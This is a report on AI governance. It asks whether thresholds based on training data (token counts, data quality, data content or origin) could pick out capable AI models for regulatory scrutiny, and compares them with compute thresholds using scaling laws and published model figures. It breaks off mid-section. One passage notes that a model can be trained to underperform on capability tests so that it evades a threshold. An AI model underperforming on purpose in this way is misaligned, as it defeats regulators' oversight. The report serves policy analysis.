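# Data-based thresholds for AI regulation: which training-data criteria could signal capability, and how they could be checked

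## What a data-based threshold is and what it has to do

A data-based threshold is a rule that subjects an artificial intelligence (AI) model to regulatory scrutiny because of the data its developer used to train it. The rule might depend on the data's quantity, quality, subject or source. Legislators who wanted to single out the most capable models have mostly used training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule that applies above a stated number of operations is a compute threshold.

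Both are meant to help a regulator decide which models to examine closely. It cannot examine them all, since thorough testing takes specialists and a good deal of effort, and most models pose no large-scale danger. It therefore needs a quick way to pick out the few worth a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call this an initial filter and point to precedents in other fields. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million average monthly users has to assess the systemic risks it creates. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration. For AI, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest a filter that catches the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

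The filter has to work before a company releases the model, and if possible before training starts, because some precautions, such as protecting a half-trained model from theft, only make sense during training. It does not have to decide what happens next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, and can determine whether its developer must add safety measures. Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper considers risk thresholds the best guide in principle, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use that way. Because a first filter doesn't have to make the later decisions, it can be fairly crude. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary evaluation, while a miss may mean that nobody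 outside the company examines the model.

### Training data, tokens and epochs

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a dataset of about 16.2 billion words that became 22.9 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word. Another tokenizer would give a different count for the same text, so a law that sets its threshold in tokens needs either a standard way of counting or some tolerance.

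Training has two main stages, which Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and match human preferences, and strengthens particular skills such as coding or using software tools.

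Pretraining and post-training can use vastly different amounts of data. Erben and colleagues examine one post-training step for Tülu 405B, a further-trained version of the Llama model. In this step, the developer adjusted the model using preferences between alternative answers. It used about 150 million tokens, around a hundred-thousandth of what Meta had used in pretraining. Average test scores rose only slightly, but Erben and colleagues warn that small-scale techniques of this sort can significantly improve specific capabilities, including ones that matter for systemic risk. A threshold on total tokens would barely register such a step.

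The size of a dataset also differs from the number of tokens a model processes, because developers can run through the same data more than once. Each full pass is an epoch, so a model trained for R epochs on U unique tokens processes D = R × U tokens. Repeated tokens are still worth quite a lot for the first few passes. In an experiment from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens. Its final loss, the error in predicting text held back from training, was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

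Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens more exactly, by how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement in loss. They found that a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300. The models were small, with at most 361 million parameters in the main set of runs, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest systems. Even so, if a threshold counts unique tokens, a developer can stay under it by training for a few extra passes on a smaller dataset, and lose very little. A threshold based on tokens seen would count the tenth pass over a text as much as the first, although the model learns far less from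 it.

### What compute already contains

Training compute has a simple approximate formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations), N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens seen. The 6 comes from counting the operations for one token, as Kaplan and colleagues did. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Half of these carry the error signal back to earlier layers, and half compute the correction for each parameter. The total is therefore 6N per token.

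The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. In Llama 3.1 405B every parameter is active, so the sum is short:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates tokens in a passage to one another. That compute grows with the length of the passage. When Erben and colleagues included the finer details, they got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%, which matters little for rules set in powers of ten.

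The two best-known compute thresholds are the European Union's, at 10^25 FLOP, and a former American one, at 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was nearly four times the first and a little more than a third of the second. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the European threshold has high-impact capabilities, which places it in the class with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. In the United States, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers above the American threshold to report to the government on their training plans, security measures and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office.

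Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining operations in the total, partly because post-training then usually added only around 1%. But the EU chose a cumulative figure that includes post-training. That now looks like the safer choice, since developers have started to put much more computation into the later stages.

Compute already reflects the quantity of data, because D is one of the factors in the formula. If a developer doubles the tokens and keeps the model the same size, compute doubles. But nobody can work out the quantity of data from compute alone. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on building multilingual datasets, lists three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 36 trillion tokens. Their compute ranges more than fourfold, from 3.7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Different datasets can also require the same compute. The Llama figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP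 would also fit a model a tenth of the size trained on ten times the data, or the same model trained four times over on 3.9 trillion unique tokens.

Heim and Koessler accept compute as an indirect measure of data quantity, assuming that developers split compute between parameters and data in the most efficient way. Developers often have reasons to choose a different split. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than the most efficient split would require, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run.

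The formula does not account for any other property of the data. Roughly half of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. If Meta had used 15.6 trillion tokens of celebrity gossip instead, the compute would have been the same, but the model would have been much less useful. Even small changes in the mix can matter. When Meta added the training questions from a school mathematics benchmark at the end of pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark's validation set improved by 24%. The 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, so the effect of content also depends on model size.

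### Four kinds of data criterion

A data criterion could cover some of what the compute figure leaves out. The possible criteria concern the amount, quality, content or origin of the data.

The amount of training data is the most direct criterion. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists dataset size, "for example measured through tokens", among the considerations for designating a model as having systemic risk. The annex sets no number for dataset size, so officials weigh it as a factor rather than apply it as a threshold. A threshold would name a figure, say 10 trillion tokens, and apply automatically to any model trained on more.

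The same point of the annex also lists quality, without specifying whether this means accuracy, variety, freedom from duplicates or the density of useful information. A workable rule would have to define it, for instance by counting only tokens that pass a set filter.

The clearest example of a threshold based on data content is in the American order, which set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", a thousand times lower than its general one. The kind of data only lowered the amount of compute needed to bring a model into scope. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that legislators writing this type of rule must decide what share of the training data must be of the specified kind, and that this share may be hard to verify afterwards.

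Origin concerns who or what produced the data. A rule could cover a small model because its developer trained it on the outputs of a systemic-risk model, a technique known as distillation. Such outputs are a form of synthetic data, which compute accounting does not fully capture. Erben and colleagues point out that synthetic data uses compute at three stages: training the model that generates it, running that model, and training the new model on the result. The formula above, applied to the new model, covers only the last stage. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the total, but the report recommends leaving it out where the data could also be used to train other models, partly because auditors can rarely tell which model wrote a text.

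### The tests a trigger must pass

Heim and Koessler say a good trigger should track risk, spare small developers, and be easy to measure, hard to evade, known early and checkable by outsiders. The law journal article gives much the same list. These criteria don't inherently favour compute or data, though Heim and Koessler rate compute higher overall.

Tracking risk is the most important of these requirements and the hardest to meet. A data-based threshold could track risk because more training lowers a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability allows greater harm. Each link is loose, especially the last, because harm also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. The link between training and loss has the best evidence, and it holds for data as well as compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that when the dataset was the limiting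 factor, loss was proportional to D^(-0.095), where D is the size of the dataset, so doubling the data cut loss by about 6%. The gains shrank when the dataset grew but the model did not.

A property of training data is easy to measure if two competent people should get the same number with little effort. Token counts come close to this once people agree on a tokenizer. Data quality is not close, since Heim and Koessler found no objective or standard measure for it.

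A threshold is hard to evade if a developer can only get below it by making a weaker model. Compute thresholds are hard to evade in this way, at least for a given training method. Thresholds based on capability test scores are easier to evade, because a developer can train a model to underperform on the test. A data-based threshold would also be easy to evade if a developer could change the reported figure, for example by relabelling a source, without losing capability.

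How early a developer knows the figure depends partly on how companies plan. In Erben and colleagues' timeline for a large model, the developer roughly settles the amount of training data one to three months before training begins, and fixes the final configuration between a few days and two weeks before. Developers can also know the content of the data early. Meta chose the data mixture for Llama 3 by training small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict how a large model would perform.

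Outsiders can check a threshold more easily when someone other than the developer holds the evidence. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many were used and for how long, so it can estimate compute from the chips' speed and typical rate of use without seeing the data. But the developer usually holds the details of the dataset and may regard them as trade secrets.

The last test is cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million in 2024, counting only chip rental for the final training run, and expected both figures to fall as hardware improved. Universities and small firms rarely spend that much on one model, so a compute threshold at those levels would rarely cover them. A data threshold could, since anyone can download a large public dataset, and an academic biology group may well work with the sequences that worry a regulator.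 Legislators could protect these developers by adding a minimum training cost to a data criterion, as California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did for compute. The bill would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computation had also cost over $100 million.

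## Amount of data: how a token threshold would sort published models

The simplest data-based threshold is a number of tokens, and one way to judge it is to check which existing models exceed it. Many developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, report how many tokens they used in pretraining. The companies behind the most capable closed models mostly don't disclose the number, so a test on public figures leaves out the systems a regulator would most want to cover.

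The test also needs a common measure of capability. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and the best models of June 2026 score about 161. The scores' uncertainty ranges often span six to ten points. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

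### Twelve models in order of tokens

The token counts below come from the developers. The compute figures are 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Model | Released | Active parameters (total), billions | Tokens, trillions | Compute, FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 14 | 9.8 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 131.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 27 | 14 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 37 (671) | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.0 |
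| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 37 (671) | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 8 | over 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.1 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 32 (1,000) | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 32 (1,000) | 30.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 49 (1,600) | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Apr 2025 | 0.6 | 36 | 1.3 × 10^23 | – |
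| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 22 (235) | 36 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 17 (109) | 40 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.5 |

For ten of the models, these compute figures are within about 12% of Epoch AI's estimates. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, Epoch AI lists 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, two thirds more than the formula gives. Epoch AI lists 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size that Meta also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the difference may come from the estimation method.

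A different index can stand in for Qwen3 0.6B's missing score. The testing company Artificial Analysis estimates the model's score at 5 (*Qwen3 0.6B (Non-reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). It gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama a 7 (*Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B*), and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads its comparison of open-weight models with 46. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, cautions that the company revises this index, so scores from different versions may not be comparable. Even so, the gap between 5 and 46 is wide enough to place Qwen3 0.6B among the weak models.

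Suppose the regulator wants to examine models that score above 135. No model in the table scores between 133.0 and 139.6, so any cutoff in that range would select the same models. Five models score above it: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-235B-A22B. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens includes all five, along with six weaker models. It excludes only Phi-4, so it barely separates the stronger models from the weaker ones. A threshold of 15 trillion includes four weaker models and excludes one of the five stronger ones, DeepSeek-R1.

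A regulator in July 2024 might have chosen a line of 128 instead, since Llama 3.1 405B was then close to the best model available. Ten of the twelve models are above that line, and the errors change:

| Threshold, trillion tokens | Models caught | False alarms, line at 135 | Misses, line at 135 | False alarms, line at 128 | Misses, line at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
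| 15 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

No threshold in the table works well. Qwen3 0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, is a false alarm at every one. Its developer, Alibaba, trained it on as many tokens as the far stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B, so no token threshold can separate the two. Llama 4 Scout has the largest dataset but scores lower than Phi-4, which has the smallest.

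Across the eleven models with an ECI score, the rank correlation between number of training tokens and capability is about 0.2, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation between release date and capability is about 0.85. Eleven models are too few for precise conclusions, but in this group release date predicts a model's score much better than dataset size does. Newer models benefit from better training methods, more careful data filtering and much more extensive post-training.

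Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Meta trained Llama 2, its main open-weight model of 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, so a 10-trillion-token threshold would have seemed high that year. Two years later, it would have covered small models that hobbyists run at home. Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They found that the number of models covered would be more stable if the threshold moved with the largest training run to date. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

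A moving token threshold wouldn't exclude small models the way a moving compute threshold does. If it covered models trained on at least half as many tokens as the largest known dataset contains, it would currently be 20 trillion tokens, the bottom row of the table above. Qwen3 0.6B would still be near the top of the list. A small model's parameter count keeps its training compute low but doesn't limit how many tokens it is trained on.

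The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP also sorts these twelve models poorly. It catches only Llama 3.1 405B, which is now among the weaker ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just short of it. A lower threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would catch all five models scoring above 135, with three false alarms. That is better than any of the token thresholds, although it is easy to pick a good threshold after seeing the scores.

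### Why size matters more than another trillion tokens

A formula from 2022 explains much of this pattern. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the final loss with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. People usually call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team trained to test its conclusions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters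 and less than a quarter of the data, for about the same compute.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the published constants fit the data poorly and were inconsistent with DeepMind's two other methods of finding the best balance between parameters and tokens. The new constants are consistent with those methods, which suggest about 20 tokens per parameter. The last two columns of the table below give the predicted loss for models of 8 and 405 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

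| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Loss, 8 billion | Loss, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.95 | 1.82 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 2.02 | 1.89 |

The correction raises both losses but leaves the gap between them at about 0.13. The data term is the same for both models, so the whole gap comes from the size term. With the original constants, the data term is 0.084, and the size term is 0.175 for the smaller model and 0.046 for the larger.

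By comparison, increasing the training data from 10 to 15 trillion tokens reduces the loss very little for a model of any size, by 0.010 with the original constants and 0.005 with the corrected ones. A token threshold in this range would therefore separate models based on a difference in data that has little effect on loss, and would not capture a difference at least twelve times as large.

Under the formula, more data can also improve a small model only so far. Even with infinite data, a model with 8 billion parameters would have a loss of 1.86 under the original constants, still worse than 1.82. A 405-billion-parameter model would need only about 540 billion tokens to match the smaller model's 1.95, or about 180 billion under the corrected constants. It would then have the same loss with less than a twentieth of the data, and would count as the safer of the two under a token threshold.

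These are extrapolations, since DeepMind's experiments stopped at 16 billion parameters and about 500 billion tokens. The formula also predicts only the pretraining loss on one mixture of text. It can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B with slightly fewer tokens and less than a tenth of the compute. The explanation has to come from the newer model's design, data and post-training.

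More recent tests support the idea that parameters contribute something that other kinds of training can't easily replace. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-5 with two open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The open-weight models matched versions of GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis's general index but did much worse on a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, a larger model from the same family scored −30, and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored −10. Longer reasoning did not close the gap, presumably because it can't recover facts that the model never stored.

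### Why developers overtrain small models

If the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model should be trained on about 160 billion tokens. Meta trained a model of that size on more than 90 times as many. Qwen3 0.6B was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the recommended ratio. Researchers call this overtraining. It doesn't make the model worse, but the developer could have reached the same loss with less training compute by using a larger model.

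Developers train small models on this much data because a smaller model takes less computation to run, about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. According to the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss as the 8-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion. The larger model would need 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the smaller one 7.2 × 10^23. But the smaller model saves about 5 × 10^10 operations on every token it processes for users, so after about 11 trillion tokens the savings equal the extra training compute. It also needs less memory, which matters a great deal on a phone or laptop.

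In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the cost of running the model to the formula and reached the same conclusion for any developer that expects around a billion requests or more. They also trained 47 models to check whether the extra data still helped, and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the most they tried.

This gives developers a commercial reason to train the models that regulators have least reason to examine on huge datasets. Legislators could exclude these models by adding a minimum number of parameters to the token threshold. A minimum of 10 billion would remove the false alarms for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. But a rule that depends on both parameters and tokens is close to a compute threshold, because training compute is estimated by multiplying the two.

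### What counts as a token

Five of the twelve models were trained on between 14.8 and 15.6 trillion tokens, so small differences in how their developers count would determine which of them a 15-trillion-token threshold covered. The choice of tokenizer alone can change a count by more than the gap between these models. When Meta moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3, it enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary to 128,000 entries, and the average token in a sample of English text grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. At those rates, text that comes to 15.6 trillion tokens with the new tokenizer would have come to 19.4 trillion with the old one. A developer with an 18-trillion-token dataset could make the same change and report 14.5 trillion tokens for identical text.

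A regulator could avoid this by counting bytes of text, or by running one reference tokenizer on a sample from every dataset. Counting bytes introduces a different bias, because the usual encoding takes one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese or Hindi characters. But this bias is fixed, which makes it easier to manage than a count that each developer can change.

Images and video are harder to measure in tokens. A model typically divides a picture into small squares and turns them into tokens, but developers choose how many to keep. Gemma 3 represents an image of 896 by 896 pixels with 256 tokens, while Qwen2-VL, an image-reading model from Alibaba, uses about 1,000. Video increases the difference, because developers also choose how many frames per second to include.

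Some published totals already include more than text. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, and Meta included images and video in the data for Llama 4. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of either dataset would count toward a text-only threshold. Image tokens may do little for the abilities that worry regulators, such as writing malicious code, but they could matter for reading laboratory photographs or controlling a computer through its screen.

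Even the parameter count is uncertain. Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3 0.6B at 0.752 billion parameters, which would raise its estimated compute from 1.3 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. An error of that size matters little for a compute threshold, but a similar error in token counts could matter more for a token threshold, because today's larger models are much closer together in token count than in compute.

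### Repeated data

A law must also choose between unique tokens and tokens seen. The 2023 experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* produced a formula for the value of repetition. If a developer has U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, the result is about as good as training once on

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is about 15.4. With 4 trillion unique tokens and four passes (so R = 3), D' is about 14.9 trillion. A threshold of 10 trillion unique tokens would miss this model by a wide margin, although it would be nearly as good as one trained on 15 trillion fresh tokens. Chai and Xiong's newer measurements suggest that repeats lose their value somewhat faster, at least for models with few tokens per parameter.

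Both results assume fairly standard training, and researchers have since found ways to get more from the same text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train a model with a fixed dataset and unlimited computing power. Adding passes and parameters eventually made the models worse, because they began to memorise the text. The team prevented this with stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best setting was about 30 times the usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With both changes, they matched their baseline's loss using 5.17 times less data. A single, smaller model trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit of averaging.

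These experiments used only 200 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of a modern dataset, so the result for larger datasets is an extrapolation. If it holds at that scale, a developer could get the value of 15 trillion tokens from about 3 trillion.

Changing the training task can also make repetition more useful. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained models to fill in words hidden at random places in a text, whereas standard models predict the next word. Each pass hides different words, so the same text gives the model a new exercise. The models kept benefiting from repeated data for about 100 passes, but they needed more compute than standard models to do so.

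All of these methods use extra compute in place of more data. They are increasingly attractive to companies, because their computing power is growing faster than the supply of new text. They also make a threshold based on unique tokens even easier to evade. Counting every token processed in training would include repeated passes over the same text, but for a model of a given size, that count would measure little more than compute.

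### Training without a dataset

Reinforcement learning causes the most serious counting problem. A model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are the training data, and they don't exist until the model produces them.

The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules but no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its training data would have counted as zero under a threshold on collected data. Erben and colleagues list self-play among the developments weakening the link between pretraining compute and capability, and note that it has begun to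 appear in language models.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much this can matter for a general-purpose model. DeepSeek built it on the same pretrained base as DeepSeek-V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In an early version, R1-Zero, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training strengthened whatever reasoning led to correct ones. R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

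DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the May 2025 update of R1 share a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a 15-trillion-token threshold would have missed all three. Yet R1 scores 6.7 points higher than V3 on the ECI, and Epoch AI estimates that it took only about 6% more compute. The updated R1 scores 2.3 points higher still, and its uncertainty range does not overlap with V3's. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

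A law could count reinforcement learning data in several ways, but none gives a sensible measure of amount. Counting the problems would produce very small numbers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a single mathematics problem, and its score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Most of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format, but 8.6 percentage points did not.

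The number of outside problems can even be zero. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a model write its own programming exercises, solve them, and check the results by running the code. The model improved at both coding and mathematics.

The alternative is to count every token the model generates during training. That at least gives a large number, but the total depends heavily on answer length. A model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning per problem would reach the threshold ten times sooner than one that writes 1,000, even if both learned the same amount. Many attempts also fail and teach the model little. Compute is easier to add up here, because generating an attempt and learning from it both use operations the developer can count.

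### A threshold that counts people

Thresholds on the amount of data can work well when the unit is close to the harm. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025. It bans or restricts transactions that would give certain countries, including China and Russia, access to large collections of data about Americans. The rule defines "large" by the number of people, or in one case devices, that the data covers over 12 months:

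| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | more than 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | more than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | more than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | more than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | more than 10,000 people |
| Names linked to other identifiers, such as device or account numbers | more than 100,000 people |

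If a company combines several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. Encrypting the records or removing the names doesn't take them out of scope. The rule can also apply to AI models. In one of its examples, a chatbot can reproduce the sensitive personal data in its training set, so the company that made it may not knowingly license it to people covered by the ban.

The number of people in the data is also an imperfect measure, since one official's medical file may be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a thousand others. But each additional person is one more whose privacy is at risk, whatever the company later does with the records. The Justice Department could therefore set limits by how sensitive each kind of record is, with a much lower limit for genomes than for names. By contrast, the effect of an additional trillion tokens on capability depends on the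 model's size, the text it has already been trained on and the training that follows.

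## Quality of data: what filtering experiments show

A legislator might account for the quality of training data by counting only good tokens, or by setting a lower threshold for developers with unusually good data. Either rule would need a numerical measure of quality, meaning how much a model can learn from the text. Chinese limits on harmful content and filters for hazardous biology address a separate question, whether the text is lawful or safe.

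### DataComp-LM

Researchers usually judge data quality by training the same model on different datasets and comparing the scores. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a competition. It supplied 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixed the training code and the amount of compute, so entrants could change only the dataset. The competition had five scales, with models from 412 million to 7 billion parameters.

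The team's own best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, came from the following steps:

1. Simple rules removed pages that were not in English, repeated themselves a lot or lacked common words such as "the" and "of".
2. Another program removed duplicates.
3. The team collected about 400,000 documents to train a classifier. Half were examples of good text and half were ordinary web pages.
4. They trained fastText, a small and very fast classifier, to tell the two groups apart by their words and word pairs.
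5. The classifier scored every remaining page, and the team kept the top 10%.

This left about 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the original pool. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. "Good" text therefore mostly meant instructions and answers to questions rather than encyclopedia articles or books, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out.

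A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. That was 6.6 points above MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with public training data, with 40% less compute. Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but Meta used 6.6 times as much compute to train it. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover Llama 3 8B but would be far above the 2.6 trillion used for the first model, which scored only two points lower.

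Comparisons between finished models reflect differences other than filtering. For example, Li and colleagues added separate collections of code and mathematics to the final training run because their filtered web text was weak in both. The competition gives cleaner evidence because only the data varied. In those tests, the fastText classifier beat every other filter the team tried.

### What a high score means

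Later dataset builders used more than one classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with a second one, trained partly on text that a language model had rated as educational. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 24 trillion tokens, researchers trained separate classifiers for mathematics and code.

Other researchers have examined what these scores measure. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier gives a document x the score

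s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of finding such a document among the good examples, and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it in the ordinary web text. A document three times as likely in the first group scores 0.75. The score depends on both groups, so the same document could score differently if the researchers chose different ordinary pages for comparison.

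Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered with varying strictness. With most sets of good examples, stricter filtering improved the models' answers to school science questions. But it often made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The team concludes that the classifier works mainly by removing bad pages, and that its score is closer to a measure of style or subject than of general quality.

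The value of filtering also depends on how much compute the developer has. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tests than models trained on a random selection. But Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that filtering can become a disadvantage if a developer trains a large enough model for long enough. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models on each for many passes. For a model with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered text never matched the results from four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave better results than all five, because the filters had removed text that the larger models could still learn from.

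Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would overtake a lightly filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far, so filtering should remain useful for some time. The estimate rests on samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and mainly on loss rather than test scores. Still, the result makes it harder to define quality in law, because the same page could harm one developer's model and help another's.

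### Small datasets with large effects

The best-known case for small, carefully chosen datasets is phi-1, a Microsoft model for writing Python code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with 35 billion tokens of public code. They had GPT-4 rate how useful about 100,000 samples would be to a student, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to select about 6 billion tokens. They then added just under 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5.

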